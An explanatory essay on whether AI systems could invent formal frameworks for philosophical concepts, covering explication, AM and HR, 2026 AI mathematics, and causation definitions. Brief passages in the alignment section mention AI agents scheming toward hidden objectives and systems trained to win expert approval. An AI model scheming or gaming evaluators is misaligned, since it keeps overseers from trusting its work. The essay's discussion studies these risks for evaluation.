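# Whether AI systems could produce new formal frameworks for philosophical questions, and have them recognized

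## What a formal framework is, and what it would mean for one to succeed

A formal framework is a set of exact, usually mathematical definitions from which people can derive results about a concept. Many concepts that now have one began as ordinary words with loose meanings. Alfred Tarski developed one for truth in the 1930s. Philosophers and statisticians share one for degrees of belief, and several fields share one for common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. More recently, AI researchers have proposed exact definitions of agency and deception. Whether an AI system could produce such a framework, and how people should judge it if one did, are open questions.

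Formalization is the act of giving an informal concept, called the target concept, an exact mathematical definition. The resulting definition is also called a formalization. For example, a credence is how confident someone is that a statement is true. The usual formalization is a function P that assigns each statement a number from 0 to 1 and obeys the laws of probability, so a person with P(rain tomorrow) = 0.6 must have P(no rain tomorrow) = 0.4. Nobody's actual confidence is that precise, so P is slightly more exact than the concept it formalizes.

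A formalization is faithful if it answers the question people were asking about the target concept, perhaps with minor adjustments to the concept. It changes the subject if it is exact but no longer answers that question. If someone wants to know whether a piece of evidence should make them more confident in a hypothesis, P looks faithful. If they want to know what being unsure feels like, P changes the subject, and more mathematics won't help. So it makes little sense to ask whether a formalization is faithful before settling which question it is supposed to answer.

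### Carnap's requirements and Strawson's objection

Most discussion of what makes a good exact replacement for a concept starts from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called the method explication and described it at length in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists his four requirements as similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap's example, which Pinder (2018) works through in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, replaces *warmer*, as judged by touch, with *temperature*. The two concepts are similar because an object that feels warmer than another usually has the higher temperature. The new one is exact because thermometers supply explicit rules for using the word. By fruitfulness Carnap meant that a concept helps people state many general laws or theorems,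 and temperature appears in the ideal gas law. The rules and laws are also simple, though Carnap used simplicity only to choose between candidates that already met the other requirements.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. Carnap was willing to give up a good deal of similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* mentions his example of whales, which ordinary speakers once counted as fish and which biologists moved out of the category because the new grouping served research better. This changed the classification of a clear case, and hardly anyone now regrets it. But a definition that departs from ordinary use for the sake of better theorems could also be a change of subject, and Carnap's list has no rule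 for telling a good explication from a change of subject.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that the method leaves the original question unanswered. Offering a scientific definition to someone who wants to understand an everyday concept, he wrote, is like handing a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. It serves only "to change the subject". Pinder illustrates the worry with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. There seems to be no reason to say that just one of them is wrong, yet nothing can be both warm and cold, so the plate seems to be neither. Replacing warmth with temperature removes the puzzle, because a thermometer reading need not match what anyone feels, and at least one of them has misjudged it. But Jessica and Luke were asking about warmth, and the replacement doesn't explain which step in the argument about warmth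 is wrong, or why it seemed right.

Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, and that nobody blames a bacteriologist for using a microtome (a machine that cuts very thin slices) instead. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this reply inadequate. He seems right, because Strawson's philosopher has a question about the everyday concept itself, while the bacteriologist has none about pocketknives.

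Carnap's own work on confirmation is a better defence than his analogy. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap traced the problem to two meanings of "confirm". In one sense, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. In the other, E confirms H if it adds support, making P(H | E) greater than P(H). Suppose a patient has a 0.999 chance of being free of a rare disease, and a positive test lowers it to 0.95. "No disease" is still very probable, even though the test counts against it. Some of Hempel's principles concern the threshold sense and others the added-support sense. The exact definitions bear on the original puzzle here because they show that it comes from mixing the two.

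Maher describes a more general way for an exact concept to help with a question about a vague one. His example is Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G (a black raven, say) makes "all F are G" more probable. When Maher tried to state the claim exactly, he found that it was incomplete, because it left out what else the observer already knows. He then proved that the exact version is false for an observer with no background evidence. He grants that the proof alone settles nothing about probability in the ordinary sense. But his definition had matched the ordinary concept in other cases, which is some reason to trust it here, and the proof still made sense when he translated it into everyday terms. The translation is more convincing, since a good match on familiar cases is weak evidence about an unfamiliar one.

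Pinder points out that arguments like Maher's require both the everyday concept and the exact one, and that Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies only where the exact concept has fully replaced the everyday one. Strawson also thought that when a formal system does help with a philosophical problem, the help comes mostly from the informal remarks that connect its concepts to everyday ones. An AI system that proposes elegant definitions without explaining where they agree with ordinary usage and where they depart from it has therefore left out the part a critic would most need.

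### Production, faithfulness and recognition

A framework that came from a machine could succeed in three senses, which are easily confused. The first is that a system produced it at all. This is partly a question about credit. A definition is machine-originated if its main idea came from the computer system and not from its users, which may be hard to establish after they have exchanged drafts for a week. The second is that the framework is right, meaning faithful. The third is recognition, meaning that a research community adopts the framework as the way to treat the question.

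A system might produce a faithful definition of deception that nobody reads, or researchers might adopt a definition that captures something other than deception because it is easy to prove things with. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, remarks that people can learn where philosophical consensus forms over time, but that whether the consensus is right is a different question. Adoption is still evidence of faithfulness to the extent that the adopters can tell a faithful definition from an unfaithful one. How well they can do this is an empirical question, and the answer may vary a lot from field to field.

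Carnap would have objected to the word "right". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that there is no correct replacement for a vague concept, just as there is no correct choice of language. Replacements can only suit a purpose better or worse. A definition can still be faithful, because faithfulness is relative to a question. Once someone has decided what they want to know about deception, a definition either helps answer that question or doesn't, and two incompatible definitions can both be faithful, to different questions.

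### Weighing the evidence

No one can look up whether a framework is faithful, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence: theorems, examples, applications, the opinions of researchers. With any such evidence there are two things to estimate. How probable would it be if the framework were faithful, and how probable if the framework had changed the subject? Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which fixes how far the evidence should move anyone:

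odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | F) / P(E | S)

Here E is the evidence, F is the hypothesis that the framework is faithful, and S is the hypothesis that it changed the subject. The odds are the probability of F divided by the probability of S. If a reviewer would expect a result 90% of the time from a faithful framework and 30% of the time from one that changed the subject, the likelihood ratio is 3. A reviewer who started at even odds should then move to three to one, or a 75% probability that the framework is faithful. A likelihood ratio above 1 means that E confirms F in Carnap's added-support sense, at least when F and S are the only candidates.

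The formula is mainly useful for catching evidence that looks impressive but has a ratio near 1. Suppose a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, accepts all of a framework's theorems. A faithful framework would very likely pass, but so would a competently built framework for some other concept, because valid theorems can still describe the wrong concept. Passing is necessary for many purposes and rules out nonsense, but it barely shifts the odds between F and S, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the high value of P(E | F).

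The starting odds matter as well. If only one in twenty of a system's proposals is faithful, a ratio of 3 raises the probability that a given proposal is faithful from 5% to about 14%. This could be a problem especially with machines, since a system that can write a hundred frameworks in an afternoon may produce many bad ones for each good one, and someone then has to choose among them.

These numbers are judgments. Nobody has a table of past frameworks, marked faithful or unfaithful, from which to count frequencies, so the ratio gives only a direction and a rough size. The estimate can also be too high for two reasons. First, we can multiply the ratios for separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given F or S, and ten reviewers who all learned the subject from one textbook are not independent. Second, a proposer who knows the test can aim at it. If developers have trained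 a system to win approval from experts, expert approval becomes more probable under S, so the ratio falls even though the approval looks the same.

### Research without feedback

The question has become pressing because people plan to hand research over to AI systems. AI alignment is the effort to make such systems do what people intend, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes one plan for having AI agents help with it. The plan begins with agents that do empirical work, such as writing code and running experiments, and with confirming that those agents are not scheming. The paper defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and a footnote contrasts this with other common definitions, which also require the agent to behave well in training. An agent could meet one definition and not another, so the usefulness of finding that it is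 not scheming depends on the definition used.

Carlsmith's earlier essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a clear metric, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, people can check claims with experiments or the formal methods of mathematics, and the human record of evaluating such work is fairly good. In conceptual research, the remaining category, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so evaluators can only think and argue. Philosophy is his standard example, and he considers the human record of evaluating it pretty weak. The kind of thinking that produced the work doesn't affect how he classifies it. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions and came with mathematics, so Carlsmith does not class it as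 conceptual research.

A formal framework has parts on both sides of this line. Its proofs belong with mathematics, where checking works well. We judge whether its definitions fit the target concept mostly by thinking and arguing, and Carlsmith lists attempts to formalize agency among his examples of conceptual research. Correct proofs may make people too confident that the definitions fit.

He is not especially gloomy about this. When he wrote the essay, he already found frontier systems decent at philosophy, and he was unsure whether conceptual work would in practice be harder to automate than experimental work. He also notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even where they disagree about the answers, and that some questions become testable later. For example, there are now experiments on ideas about deceptive AI that were once pure theory. He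 worries about evaluation, specifically having to rely on research before any test of it exists.

Carlsmith's later essay gives an example of where that could happen. He expects highly capable systems to face constant choices about what counts as manipulating a person, in situations far from human practice and sometimes too complicated for a human to follow. Asking the human may not help, because the way the system phrases the question can decide the answer. The system then has to extend the concept of manipulation on its own. If its definition describes a different concept, people will miss some of the resulting errors because they cannot follow the cases well enough.

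## The record so far: what new concepts machines have produced

Computer programs have been producing new definitions since the 1970s. The first well-known example was AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis at Stanford. Lenat (1976) describes AM as developing new concepts in elementary mathematics, guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. AM used some heuristics to propose definitions and experiments, and others to score the results for usefulness and interest. It added its discoveries to its vocabulary so that later definitions could build on them.

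For a while Lenat believed that AM had produced a new concept, which he called maximally divisible numbers. These are the integers with more divisors than any smaller integer, such as 12, which has six. Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied them under the name highly composite numbers.

AM caused excitement. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that it seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach by amazingly simple methods, and that nothing of the kind followed. Seven years after AM, Lenat and Brown suggested in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it was limited by its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. A rule of thumb that works well in arithmetic may be useless in the fields arithmetic leads to. People still make a similar complaint about current systems.

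### How HR builds and scores a definition

HR, a later program named after G. H. Hardy and his collaborator Ramanujan, is easier to follow. Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000), in *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences*, explain that HR starts with a few concepts, each with a definition and a table of examples. The table for divisors has a row for every pair (n, a) where a divides n, so it begins (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1), (3, 3). HR then applies production rules, which are general operations that turn one or two old concepts into a new one with its own definition and table.

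HR reaches the prime numbers in two steps. The "size" rule counts the divisors of each integer n, written τ(n), which gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 for n = 1 to 5. The "split" rule then keeps only the integers whose count is 2. This leaves 2, 3, 5 and so on, defined as "integers that have exactly two divisors".

Every new concept can be used to build others, so the possibilities multiply quickly and HR has to select which to develop. It ranks concepts by a weighted sum of eight measures. One measure, complexity, counts how many concepts went into the new one, and HR's users normally favour low values because complex definitions are hard to understand. Another, novelty, is lower if earlier concepts have often divided the integers in the same way. All eight measures depend only on a concept's table and how it was constructed. None compares the definition with an informal idea that someone wanted to capture,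 because HR has no target concept.

In one ten-minute run, HR produced 233 integer sequences, of which 51 were already in the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which then had about 54,000 entries. The 51 included the odd numbers, the squares and the primes. Colton and colleagues take this as a sign that HR generates the kinds of concepts that interest mathematicians. That seems fair, but they also say they derived the production rules by studying existing mathematical concepts, so some of the credit for the rediscoveries belongs to them. The Encyclopedia also accepted seventeen sequences that HR had invented.

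HR's best-known product is the refactorable numbers, the integers n whose number of divisors, τ(n), divides n. The number 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors and 6 divides 12. HR produced the definition the first time Simon Colton, its main developer, tried it on number theory. Colton couldn't find the sequence in the Encyclopedia or in a preliminary search of the literature. He proved several results about it, including that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square, and published it in February 1999 as a machine invention. The next month Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper told him that they had defined the same numbers in 1990 and called them tau numbers, and Colton then described his example as a machine re-invention.

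The concept did attract further work. Colton conjectured that there are always at least half as many refactorable numbers up to n as primes, and Zelinsky (2002) proved this in *Tau Numbers* for all sufficiently large n. But the conjecture was Colton's, and Zelinsky used Kennedy and Cooper's name for the numbers, so HR's contribution was to draw Colton's attention to a definition that others already had.

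This is decent evidence that a simple program can pick out a definition worth studying, since Kennedy and Cooper had independently chosen the same one. It is much weaker evidence that a program could define deception, because that definition would have to match an informal notion people already have, and nobody had an informal notion of refactorability beforehand.

### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

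Most of AI's mathematical results today come from large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text from a large share of everything people have written. In May 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In early August it announced solutions to ten major problems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called these solutions extraordinarily impressive and said that one was to a problem he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

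A much larger release followed on October 6. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased internal model and estimates that each took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to the model. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, exist for 42%, although nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

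These numbers are much better evidence of problem solving than of new concepts. Someone can solve a famous problem using decades-old textbook definitions, or invent an important definition without solving a famous problem. The relevant test here is whether the release contains a new concept that other people have adopted.

A new concept is most likely to be found in the result on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced. The model's 199-page proof shows that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width in the region where they can still occur. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof includes a new sieve, which could count as a new concept. Sieves are techniques for estimating how many numbers are left after removing those with certain divisors. But the paper describes its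 contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. They also report a follow-up paper, and four other papers in the release cite the result. Those four come from the same model, so they don't show that others have taken it up, and people can build on the theorem without using the sieve.

Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release. Hardly anyone would have adopted the sieve by then, whether it was going to become a standard tool or be forgotten, so low adoption at that point is almost no evidence for either outcome.

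Assessments from earlier in the year suggest that AI systems were mostly putting old concepts to new uses. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Both were published before the October release, and the zeta proof alone isn't enough to tell whether the description still fits the other 371 problems.

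### The argument that LLMs cannot jump

Some researchers think there is a systematic reason for the lack of new concepts. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the philosopher C. S. Peirce's division of inference into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction generalizes from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that LLMs can do induction and, increasingly, deduction. But he argues that they are structurally incapable of the "jump", his term for abduction from experience to new axioms.

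Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly every observation. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects dropped in the box would fall just as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically equivalent. Zahavy infers that a machine would need a simulated physical world in which to run such thought experiments.

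It is hard to see why that should hold for philosophy. Falling objects have little to do with common knowledge, and Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences, allowing that mathematics may start from something other than physical sensation. The requirement is doubtful even in physics. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Max Planck needed no embodied simulation in 1900 when he solved the problem of blackbody radiation with E = hν, the assumption that energy comes in amounts proportional to frequency. They suggest that machines may instead lack a physical mechanism that gives errors consequences serious enough to force revision, and argue that a model running with fixed weights has none. Even if they are right about the models, it doesn't follow that invention requires such a mechanism.

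The point about missing error signals applies better to philosophy, though only partly. Zahavy grants that an AI system could plausibly find contradictions between theories, much as it finds bugs in code. Philosophical formalization often begins with a contradiction or an absurd result. Hempel's principles about confirmation, for example, led to an absurd result, which gave anyone looking for better definitions a clear failure to repair.

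Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one component of the jump, which is giving up an obvious answer when it violates the constraints. They gave models a partly specified mathematical structure and asked for the missing part. Their smallest problem has three sets, a, b and c, with one function from a to b and another from b to c. Sets a and c have one member each, and the model has to supply b. The obvious answer is that b also has one member. But the constraints allow b at most three members and require an operation on b that moves at least one member, returns every member to its place when applied twice, and leaves in place the member that a maps to. The operation must therefore swap two members besides the one that stays in place, so b must have three members.

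Fourteen models gave the obvious answer in only one of 13,300 responses to problems with constraints. In the main version of the test, three of the models gave that answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 trials with them. So the models did default to the obvious answer, but had little trouble dropping it when the constraints were added.

This counts against the idea that LLMs always fall back on the most natural continuation. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and they note that the broader question is how a model would propose those itself. Their definition of a jump is also a formalization, and it fits the question of whether models can override a default but not whether they can invent axioms.

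### Gangloff's version

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, makes the version of the argument most relevant to philosophical concepts. Some mathematics, which he calls reflexive, turns an existing human practice into a formal object. In 1936 Alan Turing defined the Turing machine by formalizing how a clerk calculates by fixed rules. George Boole had done something similar with reasoning. For Gangloff, the hard step is deciding that calculation can be formalized at all, because until someone does that there are no candidates to compare. He contrasts this with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, AI systems that propose and score many candidate constructions for problems whose statements already fix what kind of object to look for.

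The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Current systems recombine a learned stock of existing moves.
2. Recombination searches within a given kind of object and cannot add a new kind.
3. Formalizing a practice for the first time requires a new kind of object.
4. So current systems cannot do it, however much computing power they have.

Gangloff admits that premise 1 is a conjecture. His main evidence is that nearly all the headline results of autonomous AI mathematics exhibit a single object, such as a counterexample or a better construction, which a search through combinations should be good at finding. He wrote this in August, before the October release, in which Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%). The zeta result is not a counterexample, and neither is the claimed proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions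 in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed.

Gangloff could reply that people posed the October problems, while his pattern concerned systems that choose what to search for. But that reply would also exclude his best examples, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, because people posed their problems too. The pattern was never a very good guide anyway. Gowers observes that many interesting statements mix "for every" with "there exists", and that even proving a general theorem involves finding things, such as a useful intermediate property. A model could therefore prove general theorems by recombination too. The October figures remove much of the support for premise 1 but do not show that it is false.

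Premise 2 is true of HR. HR can define only combinations of its starting concepts under a short list of rules, and a longer run adds more combinations of the same sort. An LLM has no such list. At each step it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and in the standard design none of these probabilities is zero. It therefore gives some probability, perhaps a minute one, to any text, including the definition of a kind of object that nobody has thought of. Gangloff insists that his claim is about what a system can reach at all, not how fast. That seems too strong for LLMs. He can reasonably claim instead that the right definition would be very improbable, and that the system might not pick it out if it appeared.

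He also concedes that every new definition is at some level built from existing primitives. He suggests that a new concept, unlike a new combination, is usually short and makes further results provable. Nobody can apply this test until those results have been proved, so it gives no reason in advance to think a search will miss such concepts.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) defend a similar limit, using Margaret Boden's terms for describing creativity. They think AI agents can combine familiar ideas and explore a conceptual space, the range of possibilities that a field's rules define, but cannot yet transform that space. They don't think agents escape this limit by writing their own tools, because the tools still come from a probabilistic model of human language. But Turing also described his machines in human language, so the source of the text can't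 be what rules out a transformation.

### Whether more search would be enough

Gowers's version of the worry is about degree. LLMs can draw on a great deal of mathematics and keep going through a huge number of failed attempts. He thinks they may lack "nose", the sense of which directions are promising, which lets a mathematician discard most of the possibilities early. His evidence is modest, as he acknowledges. Experts often find on closer inspection that a celebrated AI solution used a fairly familiar approach. In his own sessions with ChatGPT, promising ideas tended to look worse once he thought about them, and he repeatedly got replies that his question had been reduced to a narrower one, without obvious progress.

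Gowers and Zahavy agree less than Gangloff suggests when citing their agreement as a sign that the line they draw is real. Zahavy thinks LLMs are incapable of the jump, while Gowers says he is making no claims about what they will never do, and expects them to acquire the missing ability, probably quite soon. Gowers does say that scale alone might be slow to produce it, because a system that can do a lot of brute-force search has less need to learn which branches to skip.

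With enough search, a machine may not need a sense of which ideas are promising. That is plausible for proofs, because a program can check them, and a million failures waste only computing time. It is less plausible for a definition of deception, because no similar check rejects a bad one. A search that produces a million definitions is useful only if something can tell which ones are faithful to the concept. Gangloff discusses scoring definitions by their fruitfulness, but a definition can be fruitful even if it no longer captures the original concept.

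Gangloff calls his position a bet that he says he will lose if a system proposes a new category of object whose consequences later vindicate it. He knows of no case where scaled search alone has done this. A proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince Gowers. That solution far surpassed the previous bounds, used a method unlike anything he had considered, and set off a flurry of work by others.

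Both tests take time, so a new concept from 2026 could look unremarkable for a decade. One of Gangloff's examples is entropy, which Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted from physics in the late 1950s to tell certain abstract dynamical systems apart. Donald Ornstein proved in 1970 that it completely classifies one important family of them, and mathematicians were still extending it in 2010.

Gowers warns that a seemingly original idea from an LLM may be somewhere in the model's training data. Colton similarly mistook a concept HR had produced for a new one, even though he had far less literature to search. But HR had not been given Kennedy and Cooper's work, so it rediscovered their concept independently. When an LLM produces a definition that already exists, it may be repeating one from its training data.

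### What changes when the concept is philosophical

AM, HR and OpenAI's models worked on mathematics that was already exact. None had to start with a loose everyday concept and define it, so their record is only indirect evidence about whether AI systems could produce formal frameworks for philosophical questions.

Philosophy looks easier in one respect. The main obstacle Gangloff identifies is that nothing in ordinary training marks a practice as worth formalizing unless someone draws attention to it. Researchers have been drawing attention to deception and agency for years, and a user can ask for a definition. Even Turing was prompted in this way. David Hilbert had asked in the 1920s for a general procedure for deciding which statements of logic are valid, and proving that none exists required an exact account of what a procedure is.

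The user's request leaves open which kind of mathematical object should represent the concept. Turing had to come up with one, but many philosophical frameworks borrow theirs. For example, the function P that represents credences obeys laws that mathematicians first worked out for games of chance. Applying those laws to a person's confidence was an important step, but it put a known kind of object to a new use. Gangloff himself thinks current systems could plausibly connect two fields when the quantities on both sides already exist. So even if his argument is sound, it doesn't rule out machines producing frameworks that borrow their mathematical objects, and these may well include most of the useful ones.

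Not every philosophical task calls for a framework. In Carlsmith's example, the system already has the concept of manipulation and only has to extend it. Current systems can attempt this whether or not they can jump to new concepts, and a system could extend the concept badly without proposing a definition that someone might check.

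## Test cases: does the definition sort examples correctly?

The obvious way to check a definition is to try it on examples. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a man who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after he has gone mad. Returning it would pay the debt but wouldn't be just, so the definition is too broad. A definition that leaves out something it should include is too narrow. In either case, the definition's defender repairs it, and the critic looks for another counterexample.

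Formal definitions are tested against examples in the same way. The mathematics makes it easier to tell how a definition sorts a case, but someone still has to judge how the case should be sorted.

### Language models at both ends of the argument

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game of finding counterexamples to definitions and repairing them. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. They chose ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "game" and "to forgive", and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short starting definition for each. A model then described a situation that the definition would misclassify. Another copy of the model, or a different model, revised the definition, and the revision became the next target. The instructions prohibited the revising model from switching concepts, making the definition trivial or merely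 listing exceptions.

One definition read "A game is an activity done for fun." A model produced a counterexample: a stressed professional poker player may not be having fun, but poker is still a game. All five human raters accepted it. After the definition was revised, the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five raters rejected it because they did not think such play is a game. Claude Opus 4.5, an automated judge, accepted it, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

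Drucker and Mahowald ran a longer and a shorter version of the game. In the longer one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds per chain, or 6,000 rounds in total. In the shorter one, Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds per chain, or 1,200 in total. Opus also judged both versions. To check its judgment, five people (the two authors and three philosophy graduate students) rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of self-play.

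The human raters accepted 32% of these counterexamples on average, and Opus accepted 60%. Of the 300 individual human verdicts, 96 rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted, and only 12 accepted one that Opus had rejected. So the raters accepted just under half of what Opus accepted and a tenth of what it rejected. If the raters were right, Opus was fairly reliable when it rejected a counterexample but not when it accepted one.

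But the human raters often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For pairs of human raters, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. These pairs gave matching verdicts on 57% to 78% of the items, but two people who each accepted 32% of items at random would match 56% of the time. Opus agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas from 0.23 to 0.46.

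Some of this disagreement is about the concepts themselves. One definition of "to accuse" was roughly "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the mother was making an accusation and the definition covered it, and the fifth found the definition ambiguous. A single rater's verdict on a case like this is weak evidence about the definition, much weaker than five matching verdicts, as with the poker player.

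In the 50-round chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose modestly over the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. The models probably revised the definition after every counterexample, including the bad ones, and so spent most of their effort fixing problems that weren't there. If the share had fallen because better definitions left fewer real counterexamples to find, accuracy should have kept improving. The models also tended to add lists of special cases, despite the instructions. In Opus's chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles came and went about four times per chain. Showing the models the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

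Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game under the same conditions, so the study can't show that humans would do better in 50 quick rounds. All four models are well behind the strongest systems of October 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. A stronger model might well propose better counterexamples, but it would still need to recognize when a definition should be left alone. That depends on the judgments that Opus and the human raters made least reliably.

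### Three versions of one definition

Drucker and Mahowald cite work on causation as a case where philosophers did improve their definitions over a long period. Part of that work concerns actual causation, the relation between particular events in a claim such as "the faulty brakes caused the accident". The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a formal definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015.

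Courts often use a simpler test, on which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test, even though it was surely a cause.

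Halpern and Pearl describe such a story with variables and equations. One variable is 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she doesn't, another is 1 if her rock hits the bottle, and Billy has a similar pair. Under the equations, Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's hasn't already hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Anyone can then change a variable directly and work out what would follow.

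On all three versions of the definition, an event X caused an outcome Y if both happened, X includes nothing superfluous, and Y would have depended on X under some permitted supposition about the other variables. If we suppose that Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if Suzy threw, so her throw was a cause. But supposing that Suzy hadn't thrown would wrongly make Billy's throw a cause in the same way. The definition therefore has to limit what one may suppose, and the three versions differ only in these limits.

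The 2001 version required Y to follow from X under the supposition even after any of the remaining variables were returned to their actual values. This rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy hadn't thrown, and the variable for Billy's rock hitting were returned to its actual value, 0, the bottle would stay whole even though Billy threw.

Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample in 2003, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses to compare the versions. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun:

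D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. Nobody would say that A's loading the gun caused the death. The 2001 version of the definition counts it as a cause, though, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 version doesn't, because it also requires the effect to follow from the proposed cause when only part of that supposition is made. If the only change is that C doesn't shoot, B still doesn't shoot either, so the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun.

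Later counterexamples include one from Brad Weslake, in which a lamp has three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on whenever at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so A seems to have nothing to do with the lamp's being on. But if B had been at 1, the lamp would have been on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. The 2005 version therefore counts A's position as a cause.

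Halpern's 2015 version lets people hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. In the bottle story, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. In the lamp example, B and C matched, and moving A while holding either or both fixed makes no difference to the lamp. The same change gives the right answer about the prisoner and makes the extra requirements in the 2001 and 2005 versions unnecessary.

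Halpern's repair made the definition shorter and dealt with several unrelated counterexamples at once, whereas the models in the 50-round chains often added a clause for each new case. A definition with enough clauses can fit any finite list of cases, so its fit gives little reason to trust it on the next one. A short definition that fits many cases is better evidence because it is harder to tailor to them. Halpern did know the cases when he chose the definition, however, which makes the evidence weaker than it would otherwise be.

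### Blaming the description of the case

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, deals with the prisoner another way, by adding a variable E for "A loads and B shoots", so that the prisoner dies if E or C occurs. E is actually 0, and returning it to 0 blocks the argument that made A a cause. The 2001 version then gives the right answer without revision. Halpern also proves that whenever the 2001 version makes something a cause and the 2005 version doesn't, adding variables can remove the disagreement without changing any relation among the old variables.

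So the counterexample tested the 2001 definition together with one description of the story, and either could have been at fault. Halpern doesn't claim that adding variables is always the better repair. Adding them can be unnatural, and when people use the definition to trace errors in software, the program's specification determines which variables to use.

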